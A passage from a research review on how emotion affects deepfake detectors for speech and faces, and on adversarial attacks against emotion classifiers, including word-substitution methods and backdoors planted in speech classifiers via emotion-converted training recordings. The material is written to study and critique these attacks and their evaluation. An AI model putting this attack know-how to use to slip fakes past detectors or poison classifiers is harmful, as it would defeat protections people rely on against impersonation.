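| StyleTTS2 | 39.0% | 45.0% | 35.2% | 46.8% |
| F5-TTS | 38.1% | 38.4% | 39.4% | 47.3% |
| CosyVoice | 42.2% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 47.5% |

Sad fakes were the hardest to detect with every generator. Sad, happy and angry fakes together were harder to detect than neutral ones, but with CosyVoice, happy and angry fakes were slightly easier to detect than neutral ones.

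Further training on emotional fakes lowered all the error rates, but the rate was still 13.7% on sad speech, compared with 5.8% on neutral speech. The team then made four copies of the retrained detector and trained each one further on a single emotion. The copy trained on happy speech was the best of the four at every emotion, and it did at least as well as an ensemble of all four that used an emotion classifier to weight their scores. Its error rate on sad speech was 5.8%, compared with 7.7% for the copy trained on sad speech, so the detector's trouble with sad speech apparently didn't come from a lack of sad examples. The result also counts against the idea that synthesis leaves different traces in each emotion, because the copy trained on sad speech should then have been the best at sad speech.

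### AffectDF

*AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, with about 260 hours of speech and 21 synthesis systems. The systems include text-to-speech, ordinary and emotional voice conversion, and audio-language models (chatbots that can take in and produce sound). The researchers told the audio-language models to repeat a recording word for word in another emotion. For some of the fakes, they also activated the model's neurons linked to the target emotion.

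The training set uses five of the systems and the test set uses 14 others. All the training speech comes from ESD, but the test set adds spontaneous speech from podcasts. It has 165,360 fakes and 10,108 real recordings.

The team compared five detectors: RawNet2, AASIST, XLSR-SLS, XLSR-Mamba and ProSDD. XLSR-SLS and XLSR-Mamba both use self-supervised speech features. ProSDD, which was designed for expressive speech, is trained in two stages (Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026, *ProSDD*). It first learns from real speech alone how a speaker's pitch, energy and pauses vary, then learns to tell real speech from fake. When trained on ASVspoof 2019, ProSDD had an equal error rate of 3.7% on EmoFake and 9.5% on EmoSpoof-TTS, about half the rates of XLSR-SLS.

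On AffectDF's test set, the equal error rates depended heavily on the training data:

| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on AffectDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 59.7% | 33.0% | 23.2% |
| AASIST | 56.4% | 18.0% | 36.9% |
| XLSR-SLS | 44.9% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 29.8% | 35.3% | 41.6% |
| ProSDD | 31.0% | 12.5% | 48.1% |

Good results on other datasets didn't carry over to AffectDF. XLSR-Mamba trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an error rate of 0.2% on that dataset's own test set and 0.7% on EmoFake, but 29.8% on AffectDF. Training on AffectDF consistently helped only RawNet2, and it made ProSDD almost useless on AffectDF's own test set. After this training, all five detectors had error rates between 43% and 65% on ASVspoof 2019. Error rates on EmoSpoof-TTS were only 0.4–5.5%, perhaps because its real speech comes from ESD, as AffectDF's does.

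Mahapatra and colleagues present these results under the heading "Emotion Breaks Cross-Domain Generalization", but emotion is probably not the main cause. Detectors trained on ordinary speech also do badly on AffectDF's neutral recordings. For example, XLSR-Mamba trained on ASVspoof 2019 has an error rate of 28.5% on neutral speech, barely below its overall rate. AffectDF also differs from the older datasets in its generators, speakers and recording conditions, which may explain more of the errors.

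### Is one emotion always the hardest?

Mahapatra and colleagues conclude from AffectDF that no single emotion is consistently the most difficult. They report equal error rates by emotion for 20 combinations of detector and training, including audio-language models used as detectors. Five of the 20 are:

| Detector | Trained on | Neutral | Happy | Angry | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
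| XLSR-Mamba | AffectDF | 57.6% | 52.3% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 22.3% |
| ProSDD | ASVspoof 5 | 16.3% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 50.9% | 41.8% | 48.6% |
| XLSR-Mamba | ASVspoof 2019 | 28.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 56.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 48.9% | 64.3% |

The conclusion is literally true, but it leaves out a strong pattern. Neutral speech has the highest error rate in 10 of the 20 combinations, happy speech in eight, surprised speech in two, and angry and sad speech in none. The 20 results aren't independent, since they all use the same recordings, but the split is lopsided enough to need an explanation.

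The pattern doesn't hold on other datasets. On EmoFake, the hardest emotion in the same 20 combinations is neutral seven times, surprise seven times, anger five times and happiness once. RawNet2 trained on ASVspoof 2019 even reverses its order: sad speech is the hardest for it on EmoSpoof-TTS and the easiest on AffectDF. (AffectDF's appendix repeats the EmoSpoof-TTS results with the angry and sad columns apparently swapped, which hides this reversal.)

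The conversion program affects detection even when the speakers and sentences stay the same. In *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) used two EmoFake speakers and trained a separate classifier for each speech sound to distinguish real from converted speech in the same emotion. Averaged over the 15 vowels, accuracy on surprised speech was 82% with one conversion program and 74% with the other. The hardest emotion was happiness with the first program and surprise with the second. Some sounds, such as the vowel in "book", differed much more than others between real and converted speech, and the sounds ranked in a similar order in synthetic speech without emotion.

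### Neutral speech or podcast speech?

AffectDF's pattern may have more to do with podcasts than with emotion. The researchers say the dataset is balanced across emotions, so they rule out unequal numbers of recordings as the cause. But the training set has 11,800 neutral recordings and about 18,800 for each other emotion. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because neutral speech is also often the hardest for detectors trained on other datasets. The test set has similar totals for each emotion, but the mix of studio and podcast speech varies a lot between emotions.

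Going by the published counts, about half of the podcast speech in the test set is neutral and another third is happy. If the real podcast recordings follow the same split, they make up roughly 60% of the real neutral speech and half of the real happy speech, but only a fifth or less of the real speech in the other emotions. The fakes come mostly from studio speech in every emotion. For neutral speech, a detector therefore has to separate real recordings that are mostly podcasts from fakes that are mostly studio speech. If the detector tends to label podcast audio as fake, its error rate will be high whatever the emotion.

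This matters only if the real recordings were divided by emotion as well as the fakes. The paper doesn't specify whether they were, but one of its results suggests so. ProSDD trained on AffectDF has an overall equal error rate of 22.1% on EmoFake, but at most 21.3% on any single emotion. If all emotions shared one set of real recordings, the overall rate couldn't be higher than the worst emotion's, because the threshold that gives the worst emotion its equal error rate wouldn't miss a larger share of the fakes for any other emotion.

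Another comparison points to the podcasts. XLSR-Mamba trained on AffectDF had no podcasts in its training data. Its error rate is 18% on podcast fakes and 40% on studio fakes from the same three generators. On neutral speech, which mixes the two sources, its error rate is 58%. The test set's other synthesis systems may account for some of the increase. Computing the error rates by emotion on studio speech alone would show how much of the pattern remains.

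### One threshold for all emotions

Another problem with reporting an equal error rate for each emotion is that each rate is measured at its own threshold. A deployed detector uses one threshold for all speech, and its input usually doesn't come with an emotion label.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average +1 for neutral fakes and −1 for real neutral speech. A threshold of 0 makes the two error rates equal, at 16%. Now suppose that all sad speech, real and fake, scores one point lower:

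| Speech | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Sad, with its own threshold | −1 | 16% | 16% |
| Sad, with the threshold for neutral speech | 0 | 50% | 2% |

The operator would miss half of the sad fakes, even though the equal error rates suggest that emotion makes no difference. Conversely, an emotion with a high equal error rate may have few misses but many false alarms at the operator's threshold. AffectDF's equal error rates of 57.6% for neutral speech and 22.3% for surprise therefore don't show which fakes are more likely to go undetected.

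Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, measured this effect on speech whose emotion changes partway through. For each real recording, they generated fakes with the same words and emotions. They tested seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. They set each detector's threshold at the equal error rate for speech with a steady emotion, then used the same threshold for speech whose emotion changed.

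Their best-controlled comparison uses pairs of ESD sentences joined into one clip. Both versions of a clip start with the same recording and continue with the same speaker and words, but the second sentence either keeps the first one's emotion or changes it. When the emotion changed, the share of fakes missed rose by 6.8 percentage points for XLSR-SLS and 4.3 points for XLSR-Mamba. The detectors' equal error rates rose by 1.1 and 1.6 points, and neither of these increases was statistically significant.

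The effect was larger on emotional monologues from online videos, where all seven detectors missed 9.7 to 25.3 points more fakes. RawNet2's average logit for the fakes fell by 3.25, enough to lower a 95% probability of "fake" to 42%. The scores for real speech hardly changed. This comparison is less controlled because the steady and changing recordings contain different words.

On acted conversations between two people, the changes in emotion instead raised false alarms, where detectors label real speech as fake, by up to 24.4 points. Most of the detectors already had equal error rates above 50% on those recordings, so the result is weak evidence of how a working detector would behave. The study compares steady with changing emotion, not one emotion with another. Nobody has yet published AffectDF's miss rates by emotion at one shared threshold.

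### Emotional faces

In video, emotion might also matter because an expression needs several facial muscles to move together with the right timing, which a face-swapping program might not reproduce. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) tested this with a detector that uses only facial movement.

The researchers used 232 real videos and a face-swapped version of each. Software measured the strength of 17 facial movements in every frame, and the researchers chose three to represent the main patterns: raising the inner brow, pulling up the corners of the mouth and raising the chin. They then calculated how smooth, regular and variable each movement was over ten seconds. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used eight of these measurements to label each video real or fake.

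The detector was right about 66% of the 94 test videos. It was right about 72.4% of those with an emotional expression, but only 55.6% of those without one, which is not significantly better than chance. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Videos | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real videos accepted | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 19 | 10 | 23 | 6 |
| Unemotional | 15 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

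The detector caught a larger share of the unemotional fakes than of the emotional ones, 83% against 66%. Its accuracy on unemotional videos was low because it labelled most of them fake, including 13 of the 18 real ones. At this threshold, an unemotional face would not have helped a forger avoid detection.

With so few videos, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.119). The training set also contained more emotional videos than unemotional ones. When Murphy and colleagues discarded some of the emotional videos to balance it, the accuracy gap shrank from 16.9 points to 8.9, but this reflects only three more errors on emotional videos and one fewer on unemotional ones. The gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 0.16 to 0.18, so balancing the training set doesn't settle whether the difference is real.

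Murphy and colleagues argue that face-swapping damages emotional expressions. They trained another classifier on real videos to recognise positive, neutral and negative expressions. It correctly classified 59.6% of the real test videos and 51.1% of the fakes, a difference of four videos out of 47. Recognition fell for positive and negative expressions but rose for neutral ones, which fits their explanation. When they repeated the test without balancing the training data, overall recognition was still lower for fakes, but the pattern across expressions changed. The classifier recognised negative expressions equally poorly in real and fake videos, and neutral ones slightly less well in fakes. The study covers only one face-swapping method, and newer generators may preserve expressions better.

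### Emotion as evidence of forgery

A detector can also use emotion as evidence. *EMO-BOOST* (Marik, Klemt and Rohrbach, 2026) is based on the idea that the emotion in a fake may be inconsistent over time or differ between the face and the voice.

Their system passes the video frames through a network trained to recognise facial emotion and the sound through one trained to recognise emotion in speech. It doesn't use the resulting labels ("happy", "angry"), only the lists of features from which such networks derive them. Two further networks then learn how these features change over time, and each summarises its stream in a single list of numbers. Let $d$ be the distance between the summary of a face and the summary of a voice. Part of the training minimises

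$$L=y\,d^2+(1-y)\max(0,\,m-d)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the face and voice come from the same real video, and 0 if one of them comes from a fake. The first term pulls matching pairs together, and the second pushes the others apart until their distance reaches $m$.

This emotion branch is a weak detector by itself. Even for types of manipulation included in its training data, its AUC is 0.82 on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of face and voice fakes, and 0.65 on the newer DeepSpeak v2. EMO-BOOST therefore combines it with SIMBA, an existing detector of flaws in image and sound, by multiplying their features element by element.

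The most important tests measure how well a detector catches a type of manipulation, or a family of related types, that was left out of its training data. On FakeAVCeleb, adding the emotion branch raised SIMBA's average AUC over six such tests from 0.932 to 0.953. Nearly four-fifths of the gain came from the test on cloned voices, where the AUC rose from 0.90 to 1.00. The AUC also rose from 0.81 to 0.84 on one face-swapping method, and stayed the same or fell slightly in the other four tests.

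The emotion branch brought no average gain on DeepSpeak v2. Marik and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset's scripted recordings contain less natural emotion. SIMBA had room to improve there, since its AUC on one face-swapping method was only 0.69, but the emotion branch didn't help with that method either.

None of these results are broken down by emotion, so they don't show whether a strongly emotional fake is easier to catch than a calm one. Marik and colleagues also didn't test the system against an attacker. Its two emotion networks are off-the-shelf models, so an attacker could try to perturb a fake until the emotions in its face and voice seem to agree.

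## How are emotion classifiers attacked, and which emotions give way first?

Attacks have cut the accuracy of speech emotion classifiers from about 90% to 1–2%, and classifiers for faces, music and text are vulnerable too. It is much less clear which emotions fail first, because most experiments report a single accuracy figure for all emotions combined.

### Speech

In 2024, Facchinetti and colleagues made the first broad comparison of attacks on speech emotion classifiers. They used acted recordings in German (ten actors, from the EmoDB dataset), Italian (six, from EMOVO) and English (24, from RAVDESS). They trained a separate classifier for each language and tested seven attacks on its spectrograms.

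FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack also appear in the tests on audio deepfake detectors. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) finds the spectrogram cells that most influence the label and changes only those. The remaining two attacks don't use the classifier's parameters. The pixel attack changes a few cells by trial and error, while the boundary attack starts from a misclassified input and moves it towards the original. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging setting of each attack:

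| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| JSMA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Boundary attack | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Pixel attack | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |

Guessing among five emotions would be right about 20% of the time. JSMA did the most damage while changing the spectrogram very little. On the German recordings, it changed each cell by an average of 0.003 standard deviations, equivalent to changing about 100 of the 33,408 cells by one standard deviation each. FGSM changed cells by an average of more than one standard deviation, and DeepFool by nearly two.

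Listeners could usually tell that someone had tampered with a recording, because these attacks lowered its volume. The accuracies before the attack are probably inflated, since the same actors appear in the training and test recordings.

The basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner each reduced accuracy to 5–9% but no further, even when the iterative method was given a larger budget. The remaining correct answers may come from recordings the classifier got wrong before the attack. Some attack software pushes each input away from the label the classifier gave it, whether or not that label is true, and so can push a misclassified recording into the correct emotion. If so, the accuracy after these attacks shouldn't exceed the error rate before them, and in every language it is lower. Facchinetti and colleagues conclude that the Italian classifier is slightly more resistant, but it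 also made the most errors before the attacks, which would make it appear more resistant under this explanation.

Differences between men and women were small under the white-box attacks. Accuracy was lower for men in 9 of 15 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least nine about 30% of the time. The pixel attack produced much larger gaps. In English, the classifier was right on 91.1% of recordings for both sexes before the attack, but under it was right on 41.9% of women's recordings and only 22.5% of men's. Under the same attack, accuracy was 15 points lower for men in German and 5 points higher for men in Italian. With so few actors, these gaps may reflect individual voices. They still show that two groups with equal accuracy before an attack can differ widely under a weak one, and that a strong attack can hide the difference by pushing accuracy for both groups close to zero.

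The same problem affects comparisons between emotions. If the five emotions are equally common and overall accuracy is 1.7%, accuracy for any one emotion can't exceed 8.5%, so the emotions can't differ by much. The boundary attack's 20.4% in English could mean that the classifier still recognized one emotion perfectly while accuracy on the other four fell to nearly zero, or that accuracy on all five fell to about 20%.

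The choice of labels limits the comparison further. Anger is missing from all three datasets, and Facchinetti and colleagues also removed fear from the German one, sadness from the Italian one, and calm and neutral from the English one. Only happiness and disgust remain in all three. Even a full breakdown of their results by emotion couldn't show whether anger is fragile, or whether fear gives way before sadness in German.

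Newer classifiers built on large speech networks are no sturdier. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested three such networks, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, each with a small classifier on top that chooses between four emotions. They attacked the waveform directly and limited the size of the change $\delta$ relative to the recording $x$:

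$$\|\delta\|_2\le 10^{-30/20}\,\|x\|_2\approx 0.032\,\|x\|_2$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, accuracy fell from 67.5–71.2% to 0.8–1.3%. Guessing would give about 25%. The test is strict, because a recording counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under each of four attacks.

Mousavi and colleagues also trained the networks to keep their internal features stable under attack, which raised robust accuracy on emotion to 26.5–31.5%. They then adjusted the small classifier on top so that recordings lay further from its decision boundaries, which raised it to 30–34%. Emotion had the lowest robust accuracy of the four tasks, but it also had the lowest accuracy without an attack. The defended emotion classifiers kept 46–50% of their clean accuracy, while those for identifying speakers kept 45–49%. Emotion therefore seems about as fragile as speaker identity and more fragile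 than spoken keywords, where the classifiers kept 73–77%.

As with audio deepfakes, an attacker can also train a network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, split the perturbation into two parts:

$$\delta=v\otimes m$$

The vector $v$ holds the size of the change at each point in the waveform, and $m$ holds a 1 where the change applies and a 0 where it doesn't. A penalty on the number of ones keeps most of the recording untouched. Chang and colleagues trained the network against one classifier and found that its output could also fool others. This attack is untargeted, like the ones Facchinetti and colleagues ran.

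### Faces

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported the most recent tests on faces in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*. They compared three leading classifiers with one they built from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

An ordinary classifier computes a score for each emotion from the features of the image. The diffusion classifier instead adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image and asks the generator to predict that noise, once for each caption, such as "A photo of a disgusted facial expression". The caption that gives the most accurate prediction supplies the label:

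$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after adding noise at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a model that must account for the whole image should depend less on shortcuts.

Three attacks were used on RAF-DB, a collection of internet photographs with seven emotion labels. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack, while Pixle rearranges pixels. Both need only the classifier's outputs. The third attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

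| Classifier | No attack | Square | Pixle | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0% | 69.6% | 38.6% | 16.5% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 33.8% |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 71.1% | 72.5% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion classifier | 89.2% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 72.3% |

The three ordinary classifiers are almost equally accurate without an attack and almost equally weak against Square, but Pixle hurts APViT far more than it hurts the other two. The classifiers' ranking under one attack is therefore a poor guide to their ranking under another.

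The attacks were fairly mild. Square could make only 50 queries per image, whereas NIST describes recent query attacks as typically needing up to about 1,000. APGD could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that is about 0.3/255 per value, far below the 8/255 common in tests on deepfake detectors. APGD still made APViT misclassify more than four in five images.

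The diffusion classifier's advantage may be smaller than it appears. It judges an image after adding random noise, so a gradient computed for one noise sample may be of little use for the next. An attacker who knew this would average the gradient over many samples, just as Hussain and colleagues averaged over blur and resizing to get past video detectors. Dong and colleagues don't describe such an attack, so the 72.3% is best read as accuracy against attackers who haven't adapted to the classifier.

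Dong and colleagues' results also can't show which facial expressions failed first. The confusion matrices cover only unattacked images, and RAF-DB has a different number of images for each emotion. They also used AffectNet, whose validation set has 500 images for each of the same seven emotions, but they didn't run the attacks on it.

### Music

Music emotion classifiers often predict ratings instead of choosing a label, so an attack can succeed to varying degrees. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) used 360 film soundtrack excerpts that experts had rated for anger, fear, sadness, happiness and tenderness, and for valence, energy and tension.

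The team tested whether a model is harder to fool when its predictions are based on qualities people understand. Their interpretable model first predicts seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic stability, and then computes the eight ratings as weighted sums of these. They compared it with two black-box models that predict the ratings directly from the spectrogram. One of these has the same layers as the interpretable model but wasn't trained to predict the seven qualities, which helps to rule out architecture as the cause of any difference in robustness.

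The team attacked the models with the basic iterative method, adapted to increase the error in the ratings. Before the attack, every model had a mean absolute error of 0.10–0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the error most for the two black-box models. The interpretable model's error rose much less, about as much as that of adversarially trained versions of the black-box models.

The interpretable model may be more robust because its training data was more varied, rather than because it is interpretable. It also learned from a second dataset of 5,000 excerpts labelled for the seven qualities, while the black-box models learned only from the soundtracks. The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats 360 measurements as independent when they come from 36 test excerpts and ten training runs.

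The attack was also rather crude. It could change each value by at most 0.001, but its step size was 0.002, so every step pushed each value to one end of its allowed range and the values in between were never tested. Hoedt and colleagues chose these settings by searching for the most damaging combination on validation data, but an attack with smaller steps might still narrow the gap between the models.

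This is one of the few studies to comment on individual emotions. The attack moved the black-box model's predictions much further than the other models' on ratings of tension and tenderness, while the models behaved more alike on anger and energy. Hoedt and colleagues infer that some emotions are easier to perturb than others, but they base this on plots and don't report the error for each emotion. Many of the attacked predictions fell far outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping outputs to that range would limit the damage and might change which emotion looks most vulnerable.

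### Text

Words can't be changed by a small percentage, so attacks on text need another kind of limit. *Breaking BERT* (2025), about an attack on a classifier that labels the sentiment of tweets, requires that people still read the same sentiment in the altered text, that its meaning stay the same, and that it remain fluent. A spelling mistake can preserve the sentiment and meaning but make the text less fluent.

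In a typical word-substitution attack, the attacker first finds out which words the classifier relies on. One way is to delete each word $w_i$ in turn and record how far the probability of the current label $y$ falls:

$$I_i=p_y(x)-p_y(x\setminus w_i)$$

The attacker then takes the most important word, looks up synonyms, and discards any that are the wrong part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much. If none of the remaining synonyms flips the label, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the label's probability most and moves on to the next word. The altered text $x'$ must stay close enough in meaning to the original $x$, $\mathrm{sim}(x,x')\ge s$, whereas an image attack would limit the change to each pixel. A second program usually measures the similarity, so the limit is only as reliable as that program.

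Such attacks work well on sentiment classifiers. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which changing words in film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) covers 20 widely used classifiers and four datasets, with average attack success rates from 30% to 78%. Such rates normally count only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, were the most effective.

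These results carry over less well to classifiers with many emotions, because swapping in a synonym can easily change a sentence's emotion to a neighbouring one, even though it rarely turns a positive sentence negative. Suppose a classifier labels "I was scared when the door slammed" as fear. An attacker replaces "scared" with "startled", and the label changes to surprise. The two words are similar enough to pass many similarity checks, but a human reader might also say that the new sentence expresses surprise. The classifier would then have responded correctly to a real change, yet the experiment would still record a successful attack. A fair test would have people relabel the altered sentences and count only those whose emotion they thought had stayed the same.

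### Emotional tone as a hidden trigger

An attacker who can tamper with a classifier's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. *EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used emotional tone as the trigger. It targeted classifiers that recognise spoken commands or identify speakers, so emotion was part of the input and not one of the labels.

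In one attack, a voice conversion program changed the emotion of a few training recordings, mostly neutral ones, which were then given the label the attacker wanted. With 50 or 60 such recordings, the classifier gave that label to more than 99.9% of the test recordings that carried the trigger. Earlier methods needed 250 to 600 altered recordings. Accuracy on ordinary speech changed by less than one percentage point, so an operator who checked only that figure would not notice the attack.

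Angry and happy triggers needed fewer altered recordings to reach full effect than sad and surprised ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are more sensitive to intense emotions. But the classifiers may have learned to recognise traces of the conversion program instead of the emotion. A separate emotion classifier's labels matched the intended emotion for only about three-quarters of the converted recordings, yet the trigger worked almost every time. Some of the mismatches may be that classifier's mistakes. Playing real angry speech to the compromised systems would help show whether they respond to the emotion itself. If real anger also set off the backdoor, users would trigger it by accident whenever they lost their temper, which would make it harder to hide.

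*EmoBack* (2024) found that different emotions worked best in a similar attack on speaker identification. On recordings from ESD, neutral and sad triggers were the most successful on average. The attack was less successful on RAVDESS, particularly with sad and happy speech. Success did not differ consistently between men and women. Because the ranking of emotions changed between datasets, the claim that intense emotions make the best triggers applies at most to Yao and colleagues' setup.

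### Which emotions give way first?

Very few results show directly which emotions give way first. That would take the robust accuracy for each emotion, or a confusion matrix for attacked inputs that shows which emotions the classifier mistakes each one for. The main results from Facchinetti, Mousavi and Dong and their colleagues include neither.

Errors on unaltered faces are indirect evidence of which emotions give way first. The confusion matrices for AffectNet in *FIELDS* show most errors between fear and surprise or between anger and disgust. Happy faces are rarely mistaken for negative emotions. *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes a classifier for the older FER2013 dataset that was best at recognizing happiness and surprise. It most often confused disgust with anger, and also confused fear and sadness. From these errors, one would guess that fear and disgust would fail first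 under attack and happiness last.

That guess could be wrong, because a confusion matrix counts the inputs that are already on the wrong side of a boundary and doesn't show how close the others are. Mousavi and colleagues give a formula for that distance. Their classifier multiplies a list of features $z$ by a set of weights $w$ for each emotion and adds a constant $b$. The distance from an input with emotion $y$ to the boundary with another emotion $j$ is

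$$m_{yj}=\frac{(w_y-w_j)^\top z+b_y-b_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

The label can't change as long as the attack moves $z$ by less than the smallest of these distances. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two logits, and the bottom measures how differently the classifier weighs the evidence for the two emotions. A smaller logit gap therefore doesn't always make an emotion an easier target. In the earlier example, the logit for fear is 0.5 above surprise and 2.0 above happiness. If the classifier uses similar weights for fear and surprise, the bottom of the fraction might be 0.5 for that pair and 2.0 for fear and happiness. Both distances would then be 1, and the attacker would have to move the features equally far to reach either emotion. Mousavi and colleagues summarise these distances for all classes together, but anyone with the classifier could calculate them for each pair of emotions.

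Faces that look alike are only one reason for errors on unaltered images. *Facial Emotion Recognition* attributes the low accuracy on disgust and fear to the small number of training examples, and the confusion of fear with sadness to their similarity. Rare labels create a bias in one direction. Imagine a face that fits disgust and anger equally well, and a classifier trained on ten angry faces for every disgusted one. If it has learned those frequencies, it will favour anger by ten to one, a logit advantage of

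$$\ln 10\approx2.3$$

If a classifier was trained on more examples of anger than disgust, its bias towards anger helps an attacker turn disgust into anger and hinders the reverse. Similarity between the two emotions would, by itself, cause errors in both directions. Both causes can be present at once, as they probably are for disgust and anger in FER2013. Retraining the classifier on equal numbers of each emotion would show how much of the confusion remains without the imbalance. Balancing only the test set isn't enough, because the bias comes from the training data.

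The labels may also be doubtful. According to *AU-Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Facial Expression Recognition* (2020), FER2013 is inaccurate because it had only two annotators. A later version, FERPlus, had ten people label each image and added contempt as an option. *Bridging the Gaps* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that RAF-DB had about 40 annotators per image, and cites an experiment in which an experienced psychology student identified six expressions with 89.2% accuracy. On FER2013, estimated human accuracy is only about 65.5%, below the 73.3% of the classifier in *Facial Emotion Recognition*. A classifier that agrees with the labels more often than people do may have learned the annotators' habits as well as the expressions.

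Acted speech has a similar problem. Its labels record the emotion the actor was supposed to express, and listeners recognised that emotion in only 80% of the Italian recordings that Facchinetti and colleagues used.

More annotators make disagreement visible, but researchers often discard that information. *Adaptive Graph-Based Feature Normalization for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022), for example, treats the highest-scoring label in FERPlus as the truth. Suppose five annotators chose fear for an image, four chose surprise and one chose sadness, so the official label is fear. If a tiny perturbation changes the classifier's answer to surprise, the change counts as a successful attack, although four of the ten annotators chose surprise too. An emotion with many such images will look fragile even if the classifier has only switched between two reasonable readings. Changing the answer to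 happiness, which nobody chose, would be a much clearer failure.

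## Why do some classes give way before others?

An attack changes an item's label if the perturbation budget is larger than the item's distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. If $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, this distance is the size of the smallest change that produces a different label:

$$d(x)=\min_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)$$

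A class gives way before others if many of its items lie close to the decision boundary. This can happen because another class resembles it, because the two classes' scores differ in spread, because the training data contained few examples of it, or because the classifier recognises it by a cue that small changes destroy.

### Equal accuracy, unequal distance

Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, depends only on which side of the boundary each item is on. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, pointed out that two groups with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ in robustness. For each group $P$ they plot the share of items that the classifier gets right and that lie further than $\tau$ from the boundary:

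$$I_P(\tau)=\frac{|\{x\in P:\ f(x)=y,\ d(x)>\tau\}|}{|P|}$$

This is the clean accuracy at $\tau=0$ and the robust accuracy when $\tau$ is the attacker's budget. Two curves can start at the same clean accuracy and fall at very different rates as $\tau$ increases.

Suppose a classifier labels an item A if its score is below 0 and B if it is above. The scores of class A have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of class B have a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both means are two standard deviations from the threshold, so with normally distributed scores the clean accuracy is 97.7% for each class. If an attacker then moves every score 0.8 towards the threshold, class A's accuracy falls to 88.5% and class B's to 65.5%. Class B loses more because its mean is closer to the threshold and the attack moves every score the same distance, regardless of how much the class's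 scores vary.

The operator can give both classes a robust accuracy of about 82.5% by moving the threshold to −0.27. Class A's clean accuracy then drops to 95.8% and class B's rises to 99.4%, so someone who looked only at clean accuracy would think the operator had made the classifier less fair.

Computing the exact distance to the decision boundary isn't feasible for deep networks. Nanda and colleagues used the size of successful DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks as an upper estimate. For a lower estimate, they used randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of an input and calculates a radius within which the averaged prediction can't change. They checked both estimates against a simple model with a known boundary. The attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and smoothing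 matched it in 101.

Nanda and colleagues then tested networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed in itself. On UTKFace, a collection of labelled faces, pictures of Black people and of people aged 40–60 were less robust in every network, and those of Asian people and of children under 15 were more robust. For people aged 15–25 or over 60, the result depended on the network. They conclude that both the data and the model contribute to these differences. Networks first trained on a general image collection showed some of the differences after one pass through the face data.

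The summary measure compares the areas under the $I_P$ curves. These curves also count mistakes on unperturbed inputs, so part of the difference between groups may be ordinary inaccuracy. The toy example proves that robustness can be unequal even when accuracy is equal, but the results on faces don't show how often this happens.

### Similar classes

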